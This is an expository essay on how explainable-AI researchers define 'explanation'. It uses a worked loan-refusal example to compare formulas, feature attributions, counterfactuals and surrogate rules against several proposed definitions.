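# What "explanation" means in explainable AI

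## What explainable AI asks for, and the question of definition

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people. Most of it concerns trained models. A trained model is a mathematical function with internal numbers, called parameters, that an automatic procedure adjusts until the function fits past cases. For example, a bank can train a model on old loans and their outcomes, then enter a new applicant's details and get a score. Even if the score predicts repayment well, the applicant, the loan officer and the engineer may be unable to tell why the model produced it.

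Researchers call such a model a black box. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* that a model can have a well-defined structure and still reach its decisions through a process too complex for a person to follow. Companies also keep some models hidden to protect trade secrets or to stop applicants from gaming them.

One response is to build a readable model, small enough for a person to follow unaided. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the foundations of the field, prefer this where it is feasible, but note that many modern models, including large language models, have no known readable form. For those, researchers use post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training without changing it. Three kinds of post-hoc output matter most here. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its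 share in an output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the complex one and serves as an explanation of it. Other post-hoc methods include tracing an output back to particular training examples and analysing a network's internal computations. Attribution is the most popular. About 70 per cent of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed had used it, in 16 different versions.

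The explanandum is the thing that needs explaining, the explanans is whatever does the explaining, and the explainee is the person who receives the explanation. In XAI the explanandum may be a single output or the behaviour of a whole model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses the usual labels for these, "local" and "global". The explainee may be an engineer looking for a fault, an auditor, or a member of the public who has just received an unfavourable result.

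### A refused loan and four answers

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 5:

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands) − 3 × missed payments + years in the job

An applicant earns 30,000, has missed one payment and has spent one year in her job. She scores 6 − 3 + 1 = 4, and the lender refuses her. Her neighbour has the same income and time in the job but has never missed a payment.

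| | Income | Missed payments | Years in the job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 30,000 | 1 | 1 | 4 | refuse |
| Neighbour | 30,000 | 0 | 1 | 7 | approve |
| Average applicant | 40,000 | 0.5 | 4 | 10.5 | approve |

The applicant asks why. Real credit models are rarely this simple, but the simplicity lets us check every answer against the truth with pencil and paper.

The lender could hand her the formula, and for a model this small there is a good case for stopping there. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", because it represents itself perfectly and is easy to understand. The formula covers the applicant, the neighbour and everyone else, but she has to work out for herself what counted against her. It also doesn't give the lender's reasons for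 penalising a missed payment by three points or for setting the bar at 5, which may be what she wanted to know.

A feature attribution does identify something specific. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, starts from the average score, here 10.5, which is the best guess for an applicant about whom nothing is known. It then adds her actual details one at a time and records how far each moves the expected score. The size of a move can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all the orders. For a weighted sum like the lender's, with inputs that vary independently, the order makes no difference, and an input's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the average value.

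- Income: 2 × (3 − 4) = −2
- Missed payments: −3 × (1 − 0.5) = −1.5
- Years in the job: 1 × (1 − 4) = −3

The three numbers add up to −6.5, the drop from 10.5 to her 4. On this account, the short time in the job contributed the most to that drop and the missed payment the least.

That ranking is odd given the formula. Without the missed payment, her score would rise by 3, to 7, comfortably enough for approval, while one more year in the job would add only 1 point. The attribution's arithmetic is still correct. The −1.5 comes from comparing her with the average applicant, who has half a missed payment, and the 3 points come from comparing her with someone who has no missed payments.

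Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, point out that every additive attribution needs a reference to compare against, and that the population average is only one common choice. Another is to set all inputs to zero. The applicant's attributions then become +6 for income, −3 for the missed payment and +1 for the job, so the missed payment is now the only thing that counts against her. With the neighbour as the reference, they are 0, −3 and 0. The lender's formula is the same in every case. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading an attribution as the effect of changing a feature, which they call a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings. An applicant who read the attributions based on the population average as a list of what would help most would put her job at the top.

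What would have helped is the business of counterfactual explanations. The standard account comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, whose own illustration is a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. In their definition, a counterfactual explanation states that a score came about because certain variables had certain values, and that with other values for those variables, and everything else constant, a different score would have resulted. The present applicant has at least three:

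- With an income of 35,000 she would have scored 5.
- With no missed payment she would have scored 7.
- With two years in the job she would have scored 5.

Each would have brought approval, and all three are true together.

Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal counterfactual to give the applicant as the smallest change that would alter the decision. But finding the smallest change requires a common measure for 5,000 of income, a year of waiting and a past missed payment, and the lender's formula does not supply one. They leave the measure open, and suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often help a person more than the single closest one. They also suggest considering what the person can change, which for this applicant would exclude the missed payment.

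They also acknowledge how far this departs from the usual meaning of "explanation." In the literature they were arguing against, explaining an algorithm typically meant trying to convey its internal logic, while a counterfactual conveys only how the decision depended on facts outside the algorithm. Many formulas other than the lender's would make the same three statements true.

The last kind of explanation is the surrogate. A well-known method called LIME runs the complex model on inputs similar to the case being explained and fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the inputs nearest the case and penalizing complexity. LIME usually fits a weighted sum, but the idea also works for rules. An analyst looking at cases like the applicant's might settle on the rule "refuse anyone with under two years in the job". Among people with her income and one missed payment, the score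 is 3 plus the years in the job, so the rule always matches the lender's decision. It fails for the neighbour, who has also been in his job for one year, because the rule would refuse him and the lender approves him.

XAI researchers would say that the rule lacks faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches how the model produced its output. How much this matters is not settled. Zhou and colleagues define an explanation as a tool that helps people understand certain aspects of a model, and say it need not capture the model's full behaviour, but they caution that an approximation can distort the logic of what it approximates. The two-year rule counts as an explanation under their definition, though their caution also applies to it.

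If the applicant asks why the lender refused her and approved her neighbour, the missed payment is the whole answer, because they differ in nothing else. The two-year rule doesn't help her, and the attribution against the average misleads her.

Anyone can read this lender's formula and check the sums, but there are still four candidates for "the explanation", which differ in content and use. So the black box cannot be the only source of the difficulty. Opening it would let the applicant see how the model works, but would not settle which of the things she could then be told would count as explaining the refusal.

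### Whether the definition has to come first

Someone who promises an explainable algorithm, or demands one, seems to need a way of choosing among such answers. The obvious plan has three steps:

1. Define "explanation".
2. List the properties that an algorithm must have in order to be explainable in that sense.
3. Build algorithms with those properties, and test for them.

Capone and Bertolaso (2020), in *A Philosophical Approach for a Human-centered Explainable AI*, find this order of work behind much of the technical literature. They reject it, but grant that it seems reasonable at first glance, and the loan example shows why. If an explanation is a complete account of how an output arises, the formula qualifies as an explanation and the two-year rule does not. If an explanation is information that a person can use to get a different result next time, the counterfactuals qualify, but the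 formula does so only for an applicant willing to do algebra. Until a tester chooses between these definitions, they have nothing definite to test for. The define-first view, as this report will call it, is that "explanation" must have a definition before anyone can state the requirements on an explainable algorithm.

Moshkovitz and colleagues, who complain that the field has no consensus on what an explanation is, arrange their demands as definitions, properties, evaluations and applications. They describe this order as a logical dependency, so research need not proceed in the same sequence. A researcher may start from a practical need, or from a property that seems desirable, and work back to the definition. But on their account, a researcher who leaves out the definition cannot expect results to accumulate.

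Courts have had to decide what counts as an explanation without an agreed definition. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. The EU's data protection regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the dispute was over what that phrase requires. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the person must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Merely communicating an algorithm is not enough, but it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, reports that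 even a detailed step-by-step account of the procedure does not suffice.

The judges therefore viewed something like the counterfactuals more favorably than something like the formula, though a three-term formula is much easier to read than anything a credit agency is likely to use. They based this on the wording of a regulation and on its purpose, which is that people should be able to understand and challenge decisions about them. This can be taken as evidence that explanation doesn't need to be defined first. A defender of the define-first view can reply that "whatever enables a person to understand and challenge the decision" is already a rough definition, and that it will cause trouble as soon as two experts disagree about whether a given text meets it.

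Step one may be unnecessary, because people can state and check requirements without it. Separately, it may be impossible, because the formula, the attribution, the counterfactuals and the two-year rule have nothing in common except that somebody might offer them as answers to "why?".

On the define-first view, defining "explanation" is necessary and possible, and the field has neglected to do it. Some philosophers think the work is mostly done already, and that XAI should borrow a theory of explanation from the philosophy of science. Capone and Bertolaso hold that there can be no theory of explanation, because explaining is describing, in conversation, to someone who knows what to do with the description. Others agree that explaining is conversational but still want a theory, and think a definition should state the role an explanation plays between speaker and listener. Still others would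 use several definitions, one for each purpose, or replace the word "explanation" with a more modest term.

The two-year rule is a fair test of where a person stands on what counts as an explanation. The rule is false as a description of how the lender decides, as the neighbour's case proves, but it is useful advice for the applicant. If she waits a year and nothing else changes, she will score 5 and get her loan.

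## How researchers in explainable AI use the word

Whether the two-year rule counts as an explanation depends on the definition, and XAI papers contain a good many. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, tried to find out how different research communities use the word by counting it. They collected ten years of proceedings, 2007 to 2016, from conferences in neural networks (NIPS), language processing (ACL), computer vision (ICCV and ECCV) and cognitive science (COGSCI). They searched for "explain" and "explanation", adjusted the counts so that they could compare years and conferences, and listed the words that appeared unusually often within 20 words of a match. (Their abstract speaks of paper titles, but few titles have room for a 20-word window.)

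The cognitive scientists used the words far more than anyone else, possibly because their field aims to explain the mind. The words appeared near "participant", "task" and "effect" in their papers, while the other three communities wrote about models and data. Those three differed less from one another, with language researchers using "explain" near features, examples and words, and neural-network researchers using it near methods, algorithms and results. Doran and colleagues conclude that authors sometimes use the term for probing a system's mechanism and sometimes for relating a particular output to its input.

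That is a lot to conclude from what they themselves call a shallow search. A search for "explain" counts a remark about how much of the variance a factor explains the same way as a promise to explain a diagnosis to a patient. The results show that the communities talk about different things when they use the word, but not that they mean different things by it.

The more lasting part of the paper is its division of systems into opaque, interpretable and comprehensible. An opaque system gives no indication of how or why it produces its outputs. An interpretable system lets the user see and understand how the mathematics turns inputs into outputs, as the lender's formula does for an applicant who can follow it. A comprehensible system may be opaque inside, but it produces words or pictures with its output that the user can use to work out how input and output are related. The lender's software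 would be comprehensible in this sense if it printed "short employment, missed payment" under a refusal. Doran and colleagues compare a doctor telling a patient what the tests indicated to a comprehensible system, and a doctor taking colleagues through the technical steps to an interpretable one.

But they argue that neither kind of system explains anything. Each supplies material from which a person builds an explanation, and people with different background knowledge may build different ones. A truly explainable system would build the explanation itself, by combining its symbols with a store of knowledge about the domain and deriving a line of reasoning. On their view, then, the lender's formula makes an explanation possible but isn't one. In the same year, Lundberg and Lee wrote that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

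### Four ways in which the definitions differ

In *XAI Handbook*, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) tabulate definitions from twelve sources. Nine define "explanation" and five define "interpretation", including two that define both. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveys what philosophy and psychology can offer XAI and adopts another definition, in which an explanation is an answer to a why-question.

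These definitions differ on what sort of thing an explanation is. Most of the dictionaries that Palacio and colleagues consulted define it as a statement, which is a product. Montavon and colleagues (2018) also define it as a product, a collection of features that contributed to a decision. Palacio and colleagues instead define it as the process of describing facts in a way that helps a person understand something about them, and they call the output of that process the "explanans". The philosopher David Lewis (1986) described it as an act in which someone with information about an event's causal history tries to convey it to someone else. Miller includes all of these: a cognitive process of finding causes and selecting among them, the product of that process, and a social process of passing the knowledge on. In the loan case, these would be SHAP's calculation, the three numbers, and the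 loan officer's attempt to take the applicant through them. If the applicant complains that the explanation was bad, she might mean any of the three.

They also differ over what is being explained. Montavon and colleagues explain individual decisions, since their features contribute to a decision "for a given example". Lundberg and Lee define an explanation as an "interpretable approximation" of the original model, which seems to make the whole model the thing explained, even though SHAP explains one prediction at a time. Miller concentrates on particular decisions because he reads the AI literature as showing that users lose trust when they can't understand behaviour they have observed. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that in XAI the word generally concerns how a model works, not how the world works. The lender's formula, for example, doesn't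 explain why people with missed payments default more often, which is a question about the world.

Researchers differ on whether an explanation has to refer to causes. Josephson and Josephson (1996) call an explanation an "assignment of causal responsibility", and Miller restricts himself to explanations that refer to causes. Palacio and colleagues don't require causes. They think it can help to learn that a model is unfair even if nobody knows why. They also judge that neither LIME nor SHAP supports a causal reading, so a strict causal definition would exclude two of the best-known methods in the field.

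Other definitions mention reasons, and "why" can ask for a reason as well as a cause. Miller borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Planets are round because of physics, and their roundness serves no purpose, but ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to roll. Similarly, somebody presumably added the lender's penalty for missed payments to avoid bad loans.

In Miller's usage, a justification differs from an explanation because it shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. If most people who scored below 5 in the past failed to repay, that would help to justify refusing the applicant, even if a clerk had refused her on a whim. But the Oxford dictionary entry that Doran and colleagues quote gives "a reason or justification" as a meaning of "explanation". Schmid and Finzel (2020), in the Handbook's table, also list justification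 among the ways people explain things to each other.

Finally, definitions differ on whether an explanation has to have an effect on anyone. Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020) define an explanation as a local approximation of a complex model by another model. A computer could check whether something meets that definition without a person reading it. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four definitions from work on software systems that could not be checked this way. Köhl and colleagues say that information explains something if processing it in a given context makes any representative of a target group understand that thing in some respect. If the target group is applicants, a text that a typical applicant couldn't follow would not be an explanation for them at all. Chazette's definition is milder and requires only that the information contribute to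 understanding. Hoffman and colleagues' view is the furthest from Al-Shedivat's. As *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) reports, they hold that explanations result from interactions and are not properties of statements.

### Explaining and interpreting

Palacio and colleagues distinguish explanation from interpretation, which assigns meaning to an explanation. For example, an explanation method may produce a heatmap, an image whose colours represent a number for each pixel. The convention that red means high relevance is part of the interpretation. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) places interpretation both before and after explanation. An analyst interprets the model, then explains it by giving someone else an account, and the recipient interprets that account, perhaps differently from how the analyst meant it.

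Afroogh and colleagues distinguish interpretation from explanation differently. They define interpretation as an attempt to find out how a model actually works inside, and explanation as an attempt to make its decisions understandable to end users, often with a surrogate model. They add that if the surrogate were completely faithful to the original model, the original would no longer be a black box and would need no explaining. So by their definitions, an explanation of a black box is always either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. People who use their definition and people who use Palacio's could argue about whether XAI explanations are reliable without at first noticing that the first definition already settles part of the question.

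Many authors don't separate the terms. Miller says outright that he equates interpretability with explainability, though he treats giving an explanation as only one of the ways in which an observer can come to understand a decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2018) define the interpreting side as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", which uses one word to define the other. The clearest case is a pair of entries in the Handbook's table:

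- Dam and colleagues (2018), on explanation: "the degree to which a human observer can understand the reasons behind a decision"
- Biran and Cotton (2017), on interpretation: "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision"

Apart from the words "reasons" and "cause", the two definitions are interchangeable. Both also read more like definitions of explainability than of explanation, because they describe a degree, and the explanation a lender sends an applicant is not a degree.

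Zhong finds three positions in the literature on how interpretability and explainability are related. On the first, a model has to be interpretable before it can be explainable, and a transparent model explains its outputs by default. On the second, every explainable model is interpretable, but some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. Researchers in the third group use the words interchangeably, particularly in surveys and applied work.

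### A suitcase word

Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, call "explanation" a suitcase word, AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a word with several meanings packed into it. They complain that researchers and users switch between technical and everyday senses, and that the field therefore produces real explanations, "just not the ones we need".

Gilpin and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the system interpreted its inputs in order to improve it. The passenger or owner may need to know that the car hit the wall to save a life. A court wants to know who is responsible for the damage, and needs the rules behind the decision. Gilpin and colleagues say that an explanation made for one of these audiences is useless to the others. They propose judging an explanation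 by the role it has to play, what its audience already knows, and what information the system has about its own reasoning.

Researchers in explainable AI describe the problem as ambiguity, but a word can cause this kind of trouble in three ways. It is ambiguous if it has several meanings, as "bat" does. It is vague if its borders are unclear, as with "bald". It is context-dependent if it has one meaning whose requirements vary with the situation. "Enough money", for example, means the same thing whether one is buying lunch or a house, though the sums differ. A writer can resolve ambiguity by choosing one meaning, vagueness by drawing a line, and context-dependence simply by describing the situation.

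The car example mostly shows context-dependence. A single definition, such as "information that lets this person understand the crash well enough for what they have to do", already calls for a different text for each of the three people. The definitions that Leue and colleagues compare also leave the target group to be filled in, and some do the same for the context or the goal. The doctor who speaks differently to patients and colleagues is another case of context-dependence. Explaining one prediction also differs from explaining a whole model, but "explanation" has the same meaning in both, just as "map" does for a map of a town and a map of a country.

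A rough test for ambiguity is to hold the person, the purpose and the explanandum fixed and see whether the disagreement remains. Some of it does. Suppose the applicant receives an accurate local approximation of the lender's model and can't follow it. She has an explanation by Al-Shedivat's definition but not by Köhl's, and no further detail about her situation would settle which is right. Cause and justification also still differ under this test, as the clerk's whim shows. In the car example, the passenger's answer gives a purpose, which would still differ from a cause if the passenger asked about both. The difference between process and product remains too, but it seems fairly harmless, since "translation" has the same double use and translators cope with it.

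Even after someone has chosen a sense and a situation, the definitions are still vague. It is unclear how much a text must add to a person's understanding to "contribute" to it. Most people would call the lender's three-term formula interpretable, but few would if it had three thousand terms, and none of these definitions gives a cutoff. Doran and colleagues accept that comprehensibility comes in degrees, and Zhong says his own definitions are not measurement scales.

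The word "explanation" is ambiguous, but less so than Gilpin and colleagues' title suggests. It is mainly unclear what an explanation has to cite and whether it has to succeed with its audience. Gilpin and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about letting the audience decide both. They cite a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found that people will accept an empty reason if it has the grammatical form of an explanation.

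### Whether there is an explanation to find

Two researchers could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether a given output has one true explanation, and whether anyone can know it. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, read the original papers behind well-known XAI methods for their assumptions on these two points. They sort the methods into four schools, which they name after philosophical traditions. Four techniques that explain image classifiers, all of them built on the same basic calculation, end up in four different schools:

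| Method | Is there an explanation to find? | What supports it? | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients: how fast the output changes with each input | Yes | It follows from the model by calculus | Logical positivist |
| Grad-CAM: gradients weighted to highlight regions of an image | Yes, but people can study it only from some standpoint | The highlighted region is where the object is | Contemporary realist |
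| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP): shares of the output for each input | Only as people define it | The resulting picture looks right | Interpretive |
| Integrated Gradients: gradients summed along a path from a reference input | Not for one input by itself, only relative to the reference | Arguments about the properties a method should have | Postmodern |

Mattioli and colleagues conclude that a small technical change can involve a large change in assumptions, and that testing a method by the standards of another school may be meaningless. They advise people in fields such as medicine, who assume that reality exists outside the human mind, to choose methods compatible with that assumption.

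The loan formula gives some reason not to rely heavily on the labels. Its gradients are its weights, 2, −3 and 1, for every applicant. For the refused applicant, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero both give 6, −3 and 1, as before. Yet LRP is supposed to rest on an explanation that exists only in the human mind, and Integrated Gradients on the view that her case has no explanation of its own. The labels therefore describe how the inventors argued for their methods, not what the methods compute. Mattioli and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that the boundaries aren't always clear and that later work may have supported a method on other grounds.

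An explanation that needs a reference can still be true. The applicant's comparison with her neighbour, for example, has a true answer, the missed payment. Mattioli and colleagues place SHAP among the realist methods because, in their view, the training data fix its reference. Still, they have found a kind of disagreement that a definition would not resolve. When two attributions conflict, someone who thinks a model's output has one correct explanation will take this as a sign that at least one of them is wrong. Someone who thinks explanations are always relative to a comparison will first ask whether both attributions used the same comparison.

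### Usage in 2026

Researchers have not settled on common terminology. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 XAI papers from the main machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. They searched for both "interpretability" and "explainability" to avoid missing relevant work. Only 11 per cent of the papers contained a formal definition of what explainability was supposed to achieve. The most common topic, in 31 per cent of the papers, was explanation in terms of concepts a person would recognise. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal parts work together to produce its outputs, came next with 19 per cent, followed by feature attribution with 18 per cent.

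Afroogh and colleagues now put "explanation" in quotation marks when they mean what XAI methods produce, and give its "vague usage" as the reason. But they mostly describe ambiguity, since they say the word ranges from rigorous scientific explanation to the stories people use to make sense of everyday life. Their glossary also defines self-explanation, in which a large language model writes its own account of why it gave an answer. Nobody has to assemble this account from symbols, so its form is close to what Doran and colleagues wanted from a truly explainable system. But Afroogh and colleagues say only that the text provides a justification for the model's behaviour. In Miller's terms, a justification alone is not an explanation, because it needn't describe how the model produced the output.

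Nobody seems to know which usage is the most common. The Handbook's table is a selection, and Zhong, who chose his sources for their variety, warns that they can't support claims about prevalence. His own definition is among the broadest. He defines explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account intended to make an outcome understandable, including its causes or reasons where the evidence warrants them. The account may answer a why-question, as Miller requires, but it may also answer "what if?" or "how could I change this?". Any answer the applicant might get from her lender could count as an explanation under this definition, even the two-year rule, as long as nobody presents the rule as the way the lender decides.

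## The case for defining explanation first

Suppose a regulator orders the lender to use an explainable algorithm, and an inspector arrives to see whether it has complied. The argument for defining "explanation" first starts from her position:

1. A requirement is useful only if someone can check whether an algorithm meets it.
2. To check it, the inspector needs a stated target.
3. The target of an explanation method is an explanation.
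4. So somebody has to say what an explanation is before anyone can state the requirement.

Most of the support for these steps comes from Moshkovitz and colleagues. They complain that XAI researchers have reversed the natural order of research by producing methods before settling what the methods should achieve. Of the 617 papers they analysed, 77 per cent proposed a new method. Of the practitioners they surveyed, 44 per cent said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

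They find definitions missing at three levels, all of which appear in the loan example. First, there is no agreed definition of "explanation", so the inspector can't choose among the lender's four answers. Second, there is none for particular types of explanation, so she can't say whether −2, −1.5 and −3 or 6, −3 and 1 is the right feature attribution. Third, many methods have settings whose meaning nobody has specified. A LIME user has to decide which cases count as near the applicant's, and whether the two-year rule is perfect or faulty depends on whether the neighbour's case counts as near.

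Their main example of a well-specified aim is finding the smallest counterfactual change. A sceptic could use the same example against step 3, because the inspector can test software against that aim without using the word "explanation".

But if the software passes, she knows only that it finds small changes. To conclude that the lender has complied, she also needs a reason to think that small changes count as the explanations the regulator asked for. A definition of "explanation" would connect what she tested to what the lender promised, which seems to me the best argument for having one.

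Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider the objection that in machine learning, successful methods often come before theory. Deep learning's successful architectures, for example, came first, and the theory is still incomplete. They reply that deep learning had a clear sign of progress, measurably better predictions, and that XAI has none. Srinivas (2026), one of the paper's authors, points in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* to ImageNet, an image-classification challenge that computer-vision researchers accepted as a measure of progress. He hopes XAI can eventually pose a similar challenge, but he isn't yet sure that its tools let anyone do something new that would be hard without them.

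ImageNet is an awkward example for the define-first view because the researchers who used it didn't have to define seeing. They needed pictures with labels that people accepted, so the example supports step 2 better than step 4. A defender can answer that people agree much more readily on whether a picture shows a cat than on which of the lender's answers explains the refusal, and that without such agreement a definition has to replace the labels. That is plausible, but then the need for a definition depends on how much people disagree about particular explanations.

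Moshkovitz and colleagues ask only that a definition fit the explanation's purpose, such as debugging or auditing, and specify what the method explains and to whom. The definition need not be purely mathematical. This request is weaker than step 4 if step 4 means one definition for everybody. The first three steps don't require a single definition, since the inspector and an engineer can work with different targets as long as each states theirs.

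Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how faithfully an explanation fits a model is therefore well-defined. They define mechanistic interpretability, one branch of explainable AI, by the kind of explanation it produces, which must be about the model, refer to real things, describe causal mechanisms and be falsifiable. The two-year rule would presumably not qualify, since no part of the lender's software applies a two-year test. In this approach, explanation has to be defined first because the exact meaning of "faithful" depends on that definition.

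### Three proposals and the refused loan

If the define-first view is right, a good definition should help the inspector sort the lender's answers. Three proposals give some idea of how well a definition can do this.

Verma, Lingenfelder and Klakow (2020), in *Defining Explanation in an AI Context*, wanted a definition general enough to guide the design of an automatic explanation system. On their definition, an explanation represents "fair and accurate assessments" that an explainer makes in order to transfer relevant knowledge about a scenario to a recipient. They spell out the parts as follows:

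- The scenario is the input, the black box and the output taken together.
- Assessments are observations or analyses of observations, usually about the system's internal workings and the factors that mattered for a given output.
- "Fair and accurate" means unbiased and highly faithful to the model.
- The representation may be text, an image or a dialogue, but it has to be acceptable to the recipient.
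- The transfer of relevant knowledge depends on how much information the recipient gains.

They give their own example of a refused loan, in which the applicant's existing loans make the risk too high. The explanation for an expert is a single phrase about multiple prior loans, while the one for a novice is a full sentence on why someone who already owes a lot is unlikely to repay. In their medical example, the expert gets the longer explanation. So the recipient's level of knowledge doesn't by itself determine how much to say.

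By this definition, the lender's formula is an explanation for an applicant who can follow it and accepts it as an answer. The counterfactuals are explanations too, since they are true and relevant to someone who wants a loan. The attribution against the average is harder to classify because its arithmetic is accurate, but it may mislead the applicant about what would help her get the loan. If it does, the definition doesn't make clear whether the lender has transferred relevant knowledge.

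The two-year rule fails as it stands because of the neighbour. If the lender adds "for people with your income and one missed payment", the rule becomes accurate and can count as an explanation. That seems right, because the missing qualification made the rule false.

Two of their other commitments fit the definition less well. They assume that only the black box's inputs and outputs are visible, yet expect assessments of its internal workings. They also claim that an explanation which follows their procedure and has the support of factual data "cannot be 'wrong'". If an analyst checked a thousand past cases like the applicant's, all of them would support the two-year rule, but the rule would still be wrong. Perhaps Verma and colleagues mean only that several explanations can be right at once, as the three counterfactuals are.

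Leue and colleagues come from requirements engineering, the part of software development concerned with what a system has to do. They want a definition that could support standards, audits and certification. Their first version defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to understanding, and it requires specifying the explanandum (the thing to be explained), a representative of the target group, the context and the goal. In their example, a smart coffee machine repeatedly fails to take Bob's order, and he later gets a message on his phone that the machine was still being cleaned. The message is the explanation, Bob represents the machine's users, and the failed order is the explanandum.

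The word "contributes" allows for partial explanations. Leue and colleagues concede that "understanding", the more difficult term, has no uniform definition. They treat a person as understanding something if that person has one or more related abilities, such as being able to interpret information about it.

Suppose the target group is refused applicants and their goal is to get approved next time. The counterfactuals count as explanations, and so does the formula if a typical applicant can use it. If the goal is instead to check the lender's sums, the formula becomes the best of the four, because the applicant can use it to recompute her score of 4. For getting approved, the attribution helps somewhat by showing that all three inputs pulled her below the average score, but it may lead her to the wrong remedy. The two-year rule is false but could get her the loan, and this version of the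 definition doesn't explicitly require truth. It leaves open whether a false rule can contribute to *understanding* the refusal.

They then derive requirements from the definition, as the define-first view recommends. For example, since the information must contribute to understanding, a system should be able to adapt the content and presentation of that information to the recipient. But they also consider a case in which the driver of an emergency vehicle asks a traffic-management system for the safest way through a junction. Because the driver needs correct information, they go back and change the definition to require that the information be "provably correct" and "measurably" contribute to understanding.

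They say that something can be an explanation without meeting these extra conditions, which they added because explanations based on false information are undesirable. The second version is therefore closer to a quality standard than to a definition of "explanation". An inspector might well prefer a quality standard, but someone could accept that standard and still hold that bad explanations are explanations.

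"Provably correct" here means deducible from correct models of the system and its context. The formula is a correct model of the lender's system, but the unqualified two-year rule cannot be deduced from it, so it fails this test. The other three answers pass, assuming the lender's averages are right. They would then need a measurement, such as a quiz on which changes would get an applicant approved.

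In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) define a *good* explanation, so their proposal is more about which explanations to prefer than about what counts as an explanation. They start from counterfactual explanations and argue that an explainer must also consider how strongly the other person already believes each fact the explanation could offer.

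Suppose the applicant knows her income and how long she has been in her job, but has forgotten that she once missed a phone bill. All three of her counterfactuals are still true, but her beliefs give the lender a reason to choose among them, and presumably it should mention the missed bill. The lender would not have this reason if she remembered the bill.

The other three answers are harder to judge by these two considerations. The formula implies every counterfactual about her case but singles out none. The attribution doesn't show what would have reversed the decision. The two-year rule combines a true counterfactual with a false generalisation.

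Mahon and colleagues argue that good explanations of what large language models write are difficult to produce. The loan example suggests one possible reason. The lender uses three inputs and a short formula, so anyone can list the changes that would have altered its decision. For a prompt of several hundred words, the equivalent list would be much longer.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, and that asking a model to explain a decision can influence that decision. It also warns that a model's behaviour varies between runs, so if an answer changes once after the prompt is edited, the edit may not have caused it.

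These are the verdicts for the refused applicant, taking the goal to be approval next time:

| | Verma and colleagues | Leue and colleagues, first version | Leue and colleagues, second version | Mahon and colleagues (good explanations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Yes, if she can follow and accepts it | Yes, if a typical applicant can use it | Correct; depends on measured understanding | Undecided |
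| Attribution against the average | Undecided | Undecided | Correct; depends on measured understanding | Undecided |
| Counterfactuals | Yes | Yes | Correct; depends on measured understanding | Closest fit; her beliefs help choose among them |
| Two-year rule, unqualified | No | Undecided | No | Undecided |

Some of these open verdicts are harmless because the inspector can settle them by checking a fact, such as whether the applicant can follow a formula. Others are a problem because they depend on words like "relevant" and "understanding", which need defining about as much as "explanation" did. Still, with two of the definitions, the inspector can exclude the two-year rule and give a reason, which wasn't possible at the start.

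### The libel defence and the lost keys

A clear definition can still pick out the wrong things. In an early December 2017 issue of Phenomenal World's newsletter *Un Coup de dés*, Jay Hodges argues that XAI researchers were reinventing the earliest definitions from a philosophical literature more than 75 years old. The main lesson of that literature, he says, is that the obvious definitions all have counterexamples.

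Not every explanation describes causes, although that is one obvious way to define explanation. Hodges asks us to imagine someone who defends herself against a charge of libel by saying that her statement was true, and that libellous statements are by definition false. This explains why the statement isn't libel, by showing that it doesn't meet one of the conditions for libel. But neither its truth nor the definition *causes* it not to be libel, in the way that a spark causes a fire.

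Another is that a factor explains an event if the event wouldn't have happened without it. Hodges finds this too broad. A drunk driver who crashes would not have crashed if he had lost his keys, because he would never have set off. But the crash is explained by his drunkenness, not by the fact that he had his keys.

Hodges also thinks this definition is too narrow, and he again uses the libel case to argue it. He says that defining the word "libel" differently wouldn't have made the statement libellous, any more than defining "tail" differently would have left horses without tails. This is less convincing, because the defence also relies on the statement being true, and if it had been false it might well have been libel. So the libel case is clearer evidence against causal definitions than against counterfactual ones.

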